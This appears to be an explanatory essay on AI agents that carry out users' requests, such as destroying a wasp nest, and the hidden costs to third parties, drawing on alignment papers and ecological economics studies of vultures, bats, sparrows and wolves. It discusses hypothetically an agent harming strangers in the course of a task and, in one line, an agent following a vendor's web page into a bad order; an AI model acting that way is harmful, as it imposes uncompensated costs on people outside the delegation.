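# How AI agents should handle user dislikes when the disliked thing benefits other people

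## What is the problem with giving users what they ask for?

An AI agent is an AI system that answers questions and also acts for a user, for example by buying things, making bookings or sending messages. People ask agents to get rid of things they dislike. Some of those things benefit other people, most of whom never notice, so an agent can do exactly what its user wants and leave strangers a little worse off. Ecologists and economists have measured the benefits of some unpopular animals, and AI researchers have studied how agents follow instructions, but there is no settled literature connecting the two.

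Suppose a user finds a wasp nest in the garden shed and tells an agent with a payment card to have it destroyed. The agent looks up pest controllers, picks one, books a visit and pays. Consumer products already come close to this. In December 2026, OpenAI opened its Dots assistants to subscribers paying $20 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on the accounts the user connects.

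### Who gains and who may lose

The user gets a shed without wasps, and the pest controller earns a fee. The family next door may also benefit, especially if someone there is allergic to stings.

The people who might lose out are harder to identify. Wasps hunt other insects, including some that eat crops and garden plants. Brock, Cini and Sumner (2021), in *Ecosystem services provided by aculeate wasps*, note that wasps carry their prey back to a fixed nest, and infer that their hunting probably has a considerable effect nearby. So the person most likely to be worse off without the nest is someone a few gardens away who grows cabbages and finds more caterpillars than usual in August, without knowing why. The increase from losing one nest is uncertain and could be close to zero.

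That gardener is a third party, someone affected by a request who is neither the user nor the company deploying the agent. The extra caterpillars are an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a decision and is not included in its price. The pest controller's quote covers a van, some chemicals and an hour of labour, but not the damage to the gardener's cabbages. An externality that helps others is an external benefit, and the nest provided one for free by keeping caterpillar numbers down before the pest controller arrived.

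The pest controller is also a third party, but one who agreed to the job and is paid for it. Both facts matter under the definition in *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022), where an AI system creates an externality when it affects others who have not agreed to the effect and whom the beneficiary does not compensate. The allergic neighbour also fits that definition, but as someone who gains, since nobody asks her to help pay for the removal. Removing one wasp nest therefore has both positive and negative externalities, and an agent that counted only the pest control lost with the nest would misjudge the overall effect.

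Ecologists call what the nest supplied an ecosystem service, meaning something living systems do that people benefit from, such as pollination, pest control or the disposal of carcasses. Brock and his co-authors sort these services into four kinds: regulating (such as pest control), provisioning (food and medicines), supporting (decomposition, seed dispersal) and cultural. They also note that wasps sting and that some species are aggressive, destructive invaders outside their native range. In those places, carrying out the same request might benefit the neighbourhood.

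Nobody in the conversation speaks for the gardener with the cabbages. The user can't see the cabbages, the pest controller sells removals, and the agent takes its instructions from the user. The gardener doesn't even know the nest exists. Approval steps don't help, because they protect the account owner and give nobody else a say. For example, one of the everyday tasks in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* is to notice that a television the user bought has dropped in price and to start a refund request once the user approves.

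Korinek and Balwit describe the general problem, in which harm can arise without an operator knowing, and the operator may have too little incentive to find out. Wasps' bad reputation makes this problem worse. Seirian Sumner, who co-wrote the wasp review, argues in the National Wildlife Federation's *Reconsidering Wasps* that people tolerate bees, despite their stings, because the public understands that bees pollinate. A user with a bee colony in the shed might well ask whether anyone could move it, but probably wouldn't think to ask the same about a wasp nest.

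### The nest and the poison

Destroying the nest can cost other people something in two separate ways, and they are easy to run together.

One problem with removing a wasp colony is that anyone who benefited from its hunting loses out, whatever the pest controller uses. How much they lose depends on what wasps do, how many other wasps live nearby and what grows in the surrounding gardens.

The other kind of harm comes from the method of removal. Suppose the pest controller uses a poison that spreads from the shed to a flower bed next door and kills the bees there. That harm would be just as bad if wasps were useless. It depends on the poison and how carefully the pest controller applies it, which a study of wasp ecology doesn't cover.

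The distinction matters because an agent can often reduce the harm from the method and still have the nest removed, by choosing a different contractor or asking the user one question before booking. It cannot reduce the harm from removing the target without giving the user less than they asked for, or at least something different. Responsibility also differs, because the user in this example explicitly chose the target but said nothing about poison, which left that choice to the agent.

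Whether something is the target or only a method depends on how the goal is described. If the goal is "destroy the nest", the nest is the target. But if the user really wants to fetch the lawnmower without getting stung, destroying the nest is only one of several methods, and some of the others may leave the wasps alive. People with wasps in the shed tend to ask for help without first working out what their goal is. Korinek and Balwit place this problem at the very start of delegation, because people have to know what their goal is before they can convey it to an AI system.

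### Aligned with the user, or with everyone

AI researchers call the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want "alignment". Korinek and Balwit object that this definition usually leaves out whose goals are at stake, and they distinguish two kinds of alignment. A system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of the externalities it imposes on others. It has social alignment when it pursues what society as a whole would want, which means counting the interests of everyone its actions touch. By "operator" they mean whoever creates, runs and controls the system. The company that builds and runs a consumer agent shares that role with the user who tells it what to do, so direct alignment here means doing what either of them wants.

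In their best example, Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network. The model succeeds, but it also makes users more politically polarised. If Mark finds out and carries on regardless, this is a failure of social alignment, because the system met its assigned goal but harmed society. If he is dismayed, the same outcome is a failure of direct alignment, because the goal he gave the model was too narrow to capture what he cared about.

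The wasp request has the same two readings. If the user would happily sacrifice the neighbour's cabbages for a quiet shed, the agent is perfectly aligned in the direct sense, and any harm to the neighbour is a social problem. If the user would have disliked the poison in the flower bed, the agent did what the user typed but not what the user wanted. The agent can't tell these users apart by the request, because both typed the same sentence. Korinek and Balwit observe that direct alignment takes account of other people only as far as the operator is altruistic, and the agent doesn't know how altruistic the operator is unless it asks.

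So an agent can work flawlessly for its user and still harm others. The paper doesn't imply that a socially aligned agent would refuse to touch the nest. It calls for the balance society would choose, and says that reducing every externality to zero is not necessarily desirable. Two firms competing for customers, for example, impose large costs on each other, and society mostly approves. The paper also says that society may not have a view on everything. People agree on some rankings of outcomes and disagree on others, which leaves what the paper calls a partial ordering. In some of the gaps, people agree that everyone should be free to choose.

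Removing a wasp nest from a private shed is plausibly one of those freedoms. Most people would presumably let a householder do it, but if Sumner is right about why people dislike wasps, that opinion rests partly on not knowing what wasps do. The distinction between direct and social alignment raises, but does not settle, the question of whether an agent should follow the preferences people have now or the ones they might have with better information.

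The law doesn't obviously help the gardener either. Under agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, an agent owes loyalty to the principal, the person who gave the instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) applies this law to AI agents in online commerce and describes four dangers: an agent may exceed its user's wishes, give a malicious user more speed and reach, quietly favour the company that deployed it, or leave a seller unaware of whom it is acting for. The wasp request involves none of these, because the agent stays within its instructions, the user means no harm, the company has no stake in the choice of contractor, and the contractor knows whose shed it is. The paper does discuss "third parties", but it uses the term for the people an agent does business with, which includes the pest controller but not the gardener.

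### Why an agent differs from a search engine

People have long killed wasps without AI, and a search engine can quickly find a pest controller, so it is fair to ask what an agent adds.

A person using a search engine decides what to do with the results. Riedl and Desai make this point about AI systems that only produce text, whose harms are real but depend on somebody interpreting the output and acting on it. A person who rings three pest controllers may hear one of them mention bees. An agent can remove this human involvement altogether. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes what might follow from a one-sentence request for a better mobile phone contract. The assistant pulls a list from a comparison site, selects an option, authorises the switch, cancels the old contract and arranges to pay the cancellation fee from the user's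 bank account.

A user's instruction can leave the method to the agent. Agency law has long dealt with incomplete instructions through implied authority, which lets an agent do what it reasonably understands the task to need. In Riedl and Desai's example, someone tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail and doesn't name a carrier, so the agent picks one. Someone who says "have the nest destroyed" likewise leaves the agent to choose the contractor, the chemical and the date, which a person using a search engine would choose themselves.

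The contrast is getting less sharp. Google has added booking buttons to the home-services listings in AI Mode, its AI search product, through partners including Angi and Thumbtack, according to *Google AI Mode With Home Services Booking Integration* (Schwartz, 2026). A person still has to press the button, but getting from a question to a contractor's visit now takes fewer steps.

Once an agent carries out a task, it can affect strangers through its actions, not only through what somebody reads. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the "externality of action". It gives the example of an agent that orders supplies for a business, which changes a rival's revenue and perhaps the risks that workers bear, though neither the rival nor the workers had any part in the delegation. The usual remedies for externalities are liability and regulation. Liability requires finding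 who is at fault, and a bad order may have several joint causes: the vendor's web page, the retrieval step that let the page in, the model that followed it and the authority that allowed the agent to order. A lost benefit must be even harder to trace. Poisoned bees leave bodies, but nobody traces a caterpillar in the garden back to a removed nest whose occupants would have eaten it.

The remaining difference is that a great many people use the same few models, so if those models tend to answer alike, one default becomes the practice of a whole population of users. The evidence that they answer alike is mixed, and people often overstate it. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put open-ended questions to 25 models, 50 times each, and looked at the 50 most similar answers to each question. Those answers came from about eight different models on average, which suggests that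 different models' answers overlap a good deal. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that much of the measured similarity arises when anyone answers the same prompt, and that the original study had no human answers for comparison. They leave open whether the effect is real. Yet in their own test, 15 models asked for a metaphor about time compared it to a river in 80.5% of 750 responses. Time was one of the least varied of their twelve topics, so this figure makes the models look more uniform than they were across all the topics.

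Shopping is a closer comparison to pest control than metaphors are. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents a mock online shop with eight products per category and told them to use their best judgment for a typical person. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands never sold. Market shares shifted substantially when Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so these particular preferences have probably disappeared.

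The inference about the shed is fairly modest. Agents from different companies may well choose different pest controllers. But within one product, a single default could determine which poison goes into a very large number of sheds, and an update could change it for all of them at once. People who hire their own pest controllers don't all switch methods overnight.

### Wasps as a test case

The question applies to much more than animals. A user might ask an agent to campaign against the bus stop outside their house, or to get the council to remove a street tree that drops leaves on their car. In each case the nuisance to the user is visible, while the benefit is spread thinly over strangers who would not think to mention it. Unpopular animals make a good test case because researchers have measured what people lost when some of them disappeared. Ecology can show that hidden benefits exist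 and are sometimes large, but it cannot by itself determine how an agent should take them into account.

Anyone designing such an agent still has to solve three problems. The first is weighing, or deciding how much a small, uncertain loss to the gardener should count against the user's plain wish to be rid of the nest. The second is disclosure, or deciding when to interrupt the user, before acting, to mention a consequence they did not ask about. The third is deference, which means doing what the user asks even when the agent would weigh the consequences differently. Users are entitled to expect this most of the time, but it is hard to say where it should stop.

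## What do unpopular species do for people who never notice them?

An agent can weigh a loss to strangers only if someone knows roughly how large such losses get. For a bus stop or a street tree, the size depends on the street. Economists have estimated it for a few unpopular animals, because the animals vanished from some places (or, in the case of wolves, came back) while people were recording deaths, harvests or car crashes.

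The strongest studies cover vultures, bats, sparrows and wolves. Eyal Frank, an economist at the University of Chicago, wrote or co-wrote three of the four and used similar methods each time, so the studies are less independent than the variety of species suggests. The evidence on wasps is of a different kind, and much weaker on monetary value.

### Vultures in India

Charles Darwin saw a vulture from the deck of the Beagle in 1835 and called it "disgusting". *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse* (Frank and Sudarshan, 2024) opens with this remark, then examines what happened when India lost nearly all its vultures.

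Vultures eat only carrion. They can strip a cow to the bones within 40 minutes, and their stomach acid kills most of the bacteria they swallow. Dogs and rats feed on carcasses too, but they leave flesh behind to rot, and they spread diseases such as rabies. India has more livestock than any other country, and Hindus don't eat cows, so farmers had a great many dead animals, which vultures disposed of for free.

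India once had perhaps 50 million vultures or more. Over 95% of them died within a few years in the late 1990s. The cause was accidental poisoning by diclofenac, a common human painkiller. After a patent on the drug expired, Indian companies began selling cheap generic versions, and farmers started giving it to their cattle in about 1994. Vultures that ate from a treated carcass developed kidney failure and died within weeks. Researchers didn't identify the cause until 2004. The government banned veterinary use in 2006, but farmers kept using the drug illegally, sometimes taking doses meant for people, and the vultures have never recovered.

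The damage to people is hard to measure. Comparing India's death rates before and after the vulture collapse is unreliable because much else changed in the same years. Comparing districts that had many vultures with districts that had few is also unreliable, because their death rates already differed. Before the collapse, the districts best suited to vultures recorded 4.2 deaths per 1,000 people a year and the others recorded 5.3, so the death rate in the vulture districts could have risen considerably and still been lower than in the others.

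Frank and Sudarshan used a standard method called difference-in-differences, which combines the two comparisons. It takes the change in the places that lost something and subtracts the change, over the same years, in the places that had little to lose:

*effect = (vulture districts after − vulture districts before) − (other districts after − other districts before)*

Suppose the recorded death rate per 1,000 people rose from 4.2 to a hypothetical 4.9 in the vulture districts, and from 5.3 to a hypothetical 5.5 elsewhere. The rate rose by 0.7 in the vulture districts and 0.2 elsewhere, so the method attributes the extra 0.5 to the loss of the vultures. The vulture districts still have the lower death rate, but that doesn't affect the estimate.

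The subtraction removes anything that affected every district equally, such as a nationwide health campaign, and anything permanent about a district, such as its soil. It can't remove something else that happened to hit the vulture districts at the same time. The method therefore assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel if the vultures had lived. Nobody can observe that, but Frank and Sudarshan found that the groups had moved in parallel from 1988 to 1993, before the collapse. The timing of the collapse also supports the assumption, because it depended on a patent rather than on anything going on in particular districts, and nobody knew then that the drug killed vultures.

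India had no district-by-district count of vultures, so the study used maps of where the three affected species could live and treated the top two-thirds of districts as vulture districts. Almost every district had some vultures, so the study compares heavy losses with light ones, which probably makes its estimate too low.

In the simplest model, yearly deaths in the vulture districts rose by 0.91 per 1,000 people relative to the others. The preferred model is more cautious and lets each state follow its own steady trend, in case some states were getting better at registering deaths. It gives 0.48 extra deaths per 1,000 people a year for 2000 to 2005, a rise of 4.7% on India's average death rate. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance, is 0.16, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.79. For 1994 to 1999, while the vultures were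 still dying out, the same model gives 0.13, which is too small to tell apart from zero.

The result is less certain than that interval suggests. It comes from the 153 districts, out of 340, that have complete records. When Frank and Sudarshan widened the sample to 324 districts and kept the state trends, the estimate fell to 0.26 or 0.16, depending on how they arranged the data, with neither clearly different from zero. In urban areas alone, it stayed at about 0.6 and remained clearly different from zero under every set of controls. A stronger urban effect makes sense because carcass dumps tend to be on the edges of towns and disease spreads faster where people live close together. The evidence for urban areas is therefore strong, but the size of the national effect depends a good deal on which districts and controls the model includes.

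Frank and Sudarshan estimate 104,386 extra deaths a year in a sample of 430 million people. (A rate of 0.48 per 1,000 across all 430 million would give about twice as many, so the estimate may cover only the vulture districts.) They value each life at $665,000, a figure specific to India, and put the damages at $69.4 billion a year.

The evidence for how the deaths happened is patchier. If rotting carcasses were to blame, places with more livestock should have suffered more. In the simpler models they did, but with the strictest controls the difference shrinks and becomes uncertain. National sales of rabies vaccine rose sharply after 1996. India's 2012 livestock census found more feral dogs in the districts that had suited vultures, but nobody had counted the dogs properly before the collapse, so those districts may always have had more. Faecal bacteria in urban water more than doubled. Each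 of these findings fits the explanation, but none would be convincing by itself.

The authors estimate that replacing the vultures with machines to process India's dead cows would cost about $768 million a year. Farmers would also have to bring the cows to the machines. A state-of-the-art machine in Delhi went largely unused for years.

### Bats in the United States

In India, nothing replaced the vultures. American farmers who lost their bats did have a replacement, and it seems to have harmed other people.

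Many North American bats eat insects, including some that damage crops. Since 2006, white-nose syndrome, a disease caused by a fungus that grows in the caves bats use, has killed huge numbers of them. It was first seen in New York and reached other counties in different years. Frank (2024), in *The economic impacts of ecosystem disruptions*, treated its spread as a natural experiment, meaning an accident that sorts places into groups almost as a researcher would in a trial. He compared counties before and after their bats died, using counties the disease had not reached to estimate what would otherwise have happened.

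Farmers in the affected counties increased their insecticide use by 31.1%, and infant mortality there rose by 7.9%. The news site ScienceAlert reports that this amounts to around 1,334 additional infant deaths. According to Frank, bats had provided an external benefit by keeping pests down for free, and when they died, farmers paid for more insecticide, which had an externality of its own because it harmed babies.

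This complicates the distinction between losing a wasp nest and spreading poison to remove it, because here losing the animals led people to use more poison.

The case for cause and effect rests largely on timing. Insecticide use and infant deaths both rose when the disease reached a county, and infant deaths didn't rise in counties it hadn't reached. Any other cause would have to spread across the country along the same path and at the same speed as a bat disease. Frank also checked several other explanations, including drug-related deaths, the local economy and changes in the crops farmers planted, and none accounted for the results.

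That is good evidence that the bats' disappearance mattered. The last step, from insecticide to infant deaths, is the least direct, because the study compares counties and can't trace a particular death to a particular field. According to an account from EPIC, the energy policy institute at Frank's university, the link between bats, pesticides and infant deaths is difficult to prove with absolute certainty.

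*Surprising New Research Links Infant Mortality to Crashing Bat Populations* (Einhorn, 2024) mentions a separate study that gives the earlier step some support. Farmland rents dropped in counties hit by white-nose syndrome, which kills bats, and this suggests that bats are valuable to farmers.

Frank estimates that from 2006 to 2017, farmers in the affected counties lost $26.9 billion through lower crop revenue and spending on pesticides, and that the infant deaths cost another $12.4 billion. The farmers had every reason to notice their losses, but a family living near the fields had no way of knowing that a bat colony had anything to do with their baby's health. UChicago News quotes Frank as saying that bats have "gained a bad reputation as being something to fear", particularly after reports of a possible connection with the origins of COVID-19.

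### Sparrows in China

China's campaign against sparrows is closer in motive to the wasp request than the loss of India's vultures or America's bats, which nobody intended. People saw sparrows doing harm and decided to get rid of them.

*Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces China's campaign against sparrows to 1955, when the government was drafting a plan for agriculture and farmers told Mao Zedong that sparrows were eating their grain. He put sparrows on a list of four pests to eliminate, along with flies, mosquitoes and rats. Sparrows do eat grain, especially in winter. But in spring and summer they eat a lot of insects, which can make up 70–80% of the diet of fledglings, and some of those insects eat crops.

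Chinese scientists knew that killing sparrows could lead to outbreaks of pests. The biologist Zhu Xi pointed out that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to eliminate sparrows in 1744, suffered such outbreaks and had to import sparrows to replace them. Mao went ahead with his campaign anyway. From 1958, millions of state employees and volunteers tore down nests, smashed eggs and banged pots and pans to keep the birds from landing until they dropped from exhaustion. They killed about two billion sparrows in two years. Insect outbreaks followed, scientists protested again, and in 1960 Mao replaced sparrows with bedbugs on his list of pests. China reportedly had to import 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union, although there is little documentary evidence for that.

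By then the country was in the worst famine in recorded history, which killed an estimated 16.5 to 45 million people between 1959 and 1961. Historians had long suspected that the sparrow campaign contributed, but this is hard to show because the government was also collectivising farms and pursuing the rest of the Great Leap Forward, its programme of forced economic change.

Frank and colleagues studied 610 rural counties, using difference-in-differences to compare those that suited sparrows with those that didn't, before and after 1958. Since nobody had counted sparrows, they estimated each county's suitability from modern bird sightings and environmental data. They took harvest figures from local histories that counties compiled decades later, when there was less reason to lie, because officials at the time had inflated their statistics to meet targets.

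A county one standard deviation more suitable for sparrows lost an extra 5.3% of its rice and 8.7% of its wheat from 1958 to 1961. The standard errors imply 95% intervals of roughly 0.5% to 10% for rice and 3% to 14% for wheat, so the campaign very probably reduced harvests, but how much is uncertain, particularly for rice. By the paper's estimate, killing the sparrows accounted for about a fifth of the crop losses during the famine.

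Nobody kept systematic records of insect outbreaks, but sweet potato harvests provide indirect evidence. Sweet potatoes grow underground, where locusts can't easily get at them, and harvests rose in the counties that had lost the most sparrows. This fits the idea that insects were destroying crops above ground, though policy also contributed to the rise, since after 1960 the government let farmers grow sweet potatoes for themselves.

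The estimate of nearly two million deaths, about 6.5% of all deaths during the famine, deserves more caution. In 1960, the worst year, a county one standard deviation more suitable for sparrows had 3.3 more deaths per 1,000 people. But pooling 1958 to 1961 with the same measure of suitability gives an estimate smaller than its standard error. A cruder comparison, between counties above and below the middle of the range, gives a clearer result of 5.1 extra deaths per 1,000 a year, with a standard error of 2.2. The total also depends on the assumption that deaths rose in proportion to suitability across the whole country.

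Even if the total is right, the sparrows' disappearance didn't cause those deaths by itself. It reduced the harvest, and then the government took too much of what was left. The government demanded more grain from the counties that had lost the most sparrows, probably because officials expected harvests there to improve. In 1960 a vice premier was still claiming that the campaign had increased crop yields. Frank and colleagues think it unlikely that losing the sparrows alone would have caused the pattern of deaths they found.

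### Wolves in Wisconsin

The wolf study runs the other way, because it measures what people gained when a disliked animal returned.

By the 1960s, people had wiped out wolves across almost all of the mainland United States. Wolves began to recolonise Wisconsin on their own around 1975, and by 2010 they had settled in 29 of the 63 counties that Jennifer Raynor, Corbett Grainger and Dominic Parker studied in *Wolves make roadways safer* (2021). The three economists examined whether the wolves had affected how many cars hit deer. About a million such collisions happen in the United States each year, killing around 200 people.

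FRB's *Les loups rendent les routes plus sûres* (2021), a detailed French summary, explains the study's method. The researchers used the same comparison as for the vultures, before and after, in counties with wolves and counties without. They also checked whether collisions with deer changed more than other collisions. If deer collisions fell by 30% after wolves arrived, but other crashes in the same counties fell by 10%, perhaps because of a new speed limit, then only 20 points of the fall could be due to wolves. This second comparison makes the study more convincing, because most things that make roads safer have no particular effect on deer.

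Deer collisions fell by 23.7% in counties with wolves, or about 38 fewer a year in an average county. The choice of model made little difference, with estimates ranging from 17.9% to 27.3%. This range is not a confidence interval because it doesn't account for chance.

Wolves reduce collisions with deer mostly by frightening the deer rather than eating them. Wolves travel along roads and other open strips, and deer learn to stay away. After allowing for the number of deer, the study still found a 17.4% fall in collisions, which leaves only about 6 percentage points for the effect of having fewer deer. The deer population would have to fall by 74% to produce the whole effect by numbers alone, far more than the wolves could have killed. Hunters can reduce deer numbers, but a short hunting season doesn't keep deer away from roads all year. The presence of wolves also seems to matter more than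 their number, because adding the number of wolves to the model made no difference. That affects whether such results apply to removing one animal or one nest.

The savings come to $10.9 million a year across the 29 counties, at an average cost of $9,960 per collision. Wisconsin pays about $174,000 a year in compensation for livestock, hunting dogs and pets that wolves kill or injure. The International Wolf Center's *New study shows wolves save Wisconsin residents $10.9 million annually* repeats the study's conclusion that the benefit is 63 times the cost. That ratio is probably too high, because compensation covers only verified attacks. It leaves out calves lost to wolves when the farmer can't prove what killed them, and the nights farmers spend guarding their herds. Still, these unrecorded costs would have to be enormous to outweigh the benefit.

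The savings are concentrated in the rural areas where wolves attack livestock, so the people who complain about wolves may also benefit from them. They are unlikely to notice the benefit, because a driver doesn't see the deer collision that was prevented, whereas a farmer who loses a calf finds the body and can file a claim.

FRB also describes an older case from Kern County, California, that closely resembles a request for pest removal. To protect livestock and pets, government programmes killed off skunks, foxes, badgers, weasels, snakes, owls, ravens and hawks. Mice then multiplied and did serious damage, some of it to the people the programmes were supposed to help.

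### Wasps

No study has compared harvests or health in counties that lost their wasps with those in counties that kept them.

There is good evidence that wasps can protect crops. In *Social wasps are effective biocontrol agents of key lepidopteran crop pests*, Southon and colleagues (2019) describe an experiment in Brazil that gave a native paper wasp, *Polistes satan*, access to sugarcane infested with the sugarcane borer and maize infested with the fall armyworm, a pest that is hard to control with chemicals. The wasps hunted both kinds of caterpillar, and the plants suffered significantly less damage.

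This experiment is better evidence than the studies above in one way: the researchers chose which plants the wasps could reach, so they didn't have to rule out a patent, policy or speed limit as the cause. But its result is narrower, because the wasps were close to plants with plenty of caterpillars. On a working farm or in a row of gardens, wasps can hunt elsewhere, other predators may eat the same caterpillars, and there may be few caterpillars to begin with. The experiment also used a tropical species and commercial crops, which is a very different situation from wasps in a shed near somebody's cabbages.

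The review of wasps' ecosystem services by Brock, Cini and Sumner collects much more evidence of this sort, on both hunting and pollination, but it can't give a monetary value for these services. The usual figure, at least $416 billion a year, is a worldwide total for biological pest control by a vast range of animals. Nobody has separated out the wasps' share, so the total isn't evidence of what a particular wasp nest is worth.

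The vulture and wolf figures have problems, but they connect the animals to deaths or collisions, and those to money. For wasps, the evidence only goes as far as the caterpillars they kill, so an agent that told a user how many dollars a nest is worth to the neighbours would be making the number up.

The lack of a figure doesn't show that the benefit is small. Before 2024, nobody had a good estimate of what India's vultures were worth either. Researchers have neglected wasps, and wasps' bad reputation seems to be part of the reason.

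### Why people like bees and dislike wasps

Sumner, Law and Cini (2018), in *Why we love bees and hate wasps*, surveyed 748 people from 46 countries about several kinds of insect. Respondents rated their feelings about each kind from −5 to +5 and chose a few words to describe it. They rated bees favourably and wasps unfavourably, often choosing words such as "honey" and "flowers" for bees and "sting" and "annoying" for wasps.

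The researchers attribute much of the gap to the difference Sumner points out in *Reconsidering Wasps*, that people know what bees do but not what wasps do. They also looked at what scientists choose to study and found far fewer publications on wasps than on bees. Dislike can reinforce itself this way, since an unpopular insect attracts less research, which leaves less to tell people about why they might want it around.

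A survey like this can show that dislike and ignorance go together, but not that one causes the other. People who already like an insect may be more likely to read about it. They may also prefer bees to wasps because bees make honey and don't bother people at picnics in August. Someone who learns that wasps eat caterpillars might come to like wasps, or might appreciate the benefit and still want the nest gone. Finding out would take an experiment in which some people learn about wasps and others don't, and both groups then decide what to do about a real nest.

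The sparrow campaign is a reason to doubt that dislike is mostly ignorance. The farmers who complained knew a good deal about sparrows and had watched them eat grain. But they couldn't see the grain that insects would have eaten without the sparrows. The same goes for a Wisconsin farmer with a dead calf and a user with wasps in the shed. In each case the complaint is accurate, and the benefit is harm that didn't happen.

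These studies don't show that every hated animal is useful. Mao's list also included flies, mosquitoes and rats because they spread disease, and killing them caused relatively little controversy. The animals in the studies are a selected group, since economists have more reason to investigate a population's collapse when they suspect that it did some damage. An animal's unpopularity tells you very little about its value to other people. Without claiming that sparrows were harmless, Zhu Xi told Mao that someone should do more research on their overall harms and benefits before deciding.

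## How far does this evidence apply to one person's request?

The studies of vultures, bats, sparrows and wolves measured what happened when an animal disappeared from or returned to hundreds of counties or districts. A user with a wasp nest in the shed wants a far smaller change, usually for a different reason. An agent that applies the studies' findings to such a request can go wrong in several ways, most of which would lead it to exaggerate the harm.

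### Accidents and deliberate removals

A cattle drug accidentally killed India's vultures and a fungus killed America's bats, regardless of where people most needed them. People acting on dislike destroy the nest in their shed but leave the one at the far end of a field, because they don't know it exists. So even many individual requests would probably thin out a species around houses long before it became scarce on farmland.

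The cause of a loss doesn't change what the animal did beforehand. A caterpillar that a wasp would have eaten survives whether the wasp died of disease or insecticide. Accidental losses are therefore good evidence of what animals do for people, but little evidence of how much damage people do by getting rid of animals they dislike.

Among the main cases, only China's sparrow campaign was a deliberate, large-scale removal. (Americans also wiped out wolves on purpose, but the Wisconsin study measured the wolves' return.) Even the sparrow campaign is a poor match for a personal request, because the government wanted to kill every sparrow in the country, while a householder stops once the birds in the garden are gone.

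An experiment with fire ants in Texas is closer in scale to one person's request. The red imported fire ant is an invasive species with a painful sting. To help a rare bird, Attwater's prairie-chicken, land managers at each of two sites treated two plots with a chemical that suppresses the ants and left two untreated. Researchers then trapped small mammals on the plots and counted their ticks. *Decreased small mammal and on-host tick abundance* reports that the ants were associated with fewer small mammals and fewer ticks on those mammals. So even a hated invader may do something useful, and removing it from a single plot can have detectable effects. But the experiment had only eight plots, and treating a whole plot removes far more ants than removing one nest.

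### Removing one and removing all

The marginal effect of a removal is the difference that one more removal makes, such as destroying one more wasp nest. It can be very different from the average value of a nest. Suppose a city's 10,000 wasp nests together save its gardeners $1 million a year. The average is $100 a nest, but losing one nest might cost the gardeners almost nothing, because wasps from other nests would catch most of the same caterpillars. Losing the last hundred nests might cost them a lot.

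Neighbouring animals of the same species can fill the gap, and so can other species. Ecologists call the second possibility functional redundancy, which means that several species do the same work, so that if one disappears the others can partly make up for it. Birds, spiders and beetles eat caterpillars too. A simple way to put this is:

*net loss = work the nest did × (1 − share of that work others take over)*

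If the wasps would have caught 1,000 caterpillars and other predators catch 800 of them instead, the neighbours get 200 extra caterpillars. Nobody knows these numbers for a real garden, and the share that other predators would catch is particularly hard to guess.

Redundancy depends on how well the replacements do the job. Dogs and rats were poor substitutes for India's vultures, and the insecticide that replaced America's bats was itself harmful. Redundancy can also fail if whatever kills one species kills its substitutes. A pest controller who sprays a whole garden may kill the spiders and beetles that would have taken over from the wasps.

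The effect of removing something can depend heavily on what happens afterwards. In *Hosts as ecological traps for the vector of Lyme disease*, Keesing, Brunner and colleagues (2009) simulated how removing animal species from a New York forest, one at a time, would affect the risk of Lyme disease, which ticks spread. In their model, opossums kill most of the ticks that climb onto them, so the effect of losing opossums depends on how many of those ticks find another animal to feed on. If a third of them do, the risk rises by 15%, and it rises considerably further if more do. Removing squirrels could reduce the risk modestly or increase it substantially.

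The 15% figure comes from a model that assumed one opossum per hectare. Losing "a single opossum" therefore left the hectare with none, and no other opossum moved in, so the figure is weaker evidence about one person's request than it sounds.

Harm may not be proportional to the number of animals removed. In Wisconsin, the presence of wolves seemed to matter more than their number. If that is right, killing one wolf out of many would hardly affect deer collisions, but killing the last one in a county could undo most of the benefit.

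### Removals that went well

The best-known removals became famous because they ended badly. An agent that learned about the subject mainly from the vulture and sparrow cases would expect every removal to end in disaster, so it also needs to know about those that did a lot of good.

The New World screwworm is a fly whose maggots eat the living flesh of cattle, wild animals and occasionally people. From the 1950s, American scientists bred enormous numbers of these flies, sterilised them with radiation and released them. A female usually mates only once, so one that mates with a sterile male leaves no offspring. By 1966 the programme had eliminated the fly's resident population in the United States, and it later pushed the species back as far as Panama, though the fly has since spread north again into Mexico. Ranchers benefited greatly, and ecologists have not documented any harm on the scale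 of the vulture collapse. Deer became more common in Texas because the maggots no longer killed newborn fawns, which presumably helped hunters but also led to more collisions with cars.

Gregory Kaebnick and co-authors (2025) ask in *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* whether people should ever go further and use genetic engineering to wipe out a harmful species everywhere. They discuss the screwworm, the malaria mosquito *Anopheles gambiae* and invasive rodents, and conclude that deliberate extinction might be acceptable, but only extremely rarely. Part of the objection is that a species may have value apart from any benefits it provides. This objection matters much less for a single request, since destroying one nest of a common species doesn't bring it noticeably closer to extinction.

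*Anopheles gambiae* is a major carrier of malaria, which kills roughly 600,000 people a year, mostly young children in Africa. Collins and co-authors (2019) reviewed what eats this mosquito and what competes with it. They found no predator that depends on it entirely. The closest is an East African jumping spider that prefers mosquitoes full of blood but also eats other prey. Other mosquitoes could take over some of its breeding sites. The review suggests that losing the mosquito would do little ecological harm, but this is a prediction from limited evidence, since nobody has yet removed the mosquito.

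Removing wasps and hornets is sometimes beneficial too. In New Zealand, European wasps compete with native birds for honeydew, a sugary liquid that insects produce on beech trees, so conservation workers poison the wasps. In 2020 and 2021, entomologists in Washington State destroyed four nests of the northern giant hornet, which attacks honeybees. Officials declared the hornet eradicated in December 2024. Each nest could have produced queens to start new ones, so the benefit of destroying even one may have been much greater than any harm from destroying an ordinary nest in a shed.

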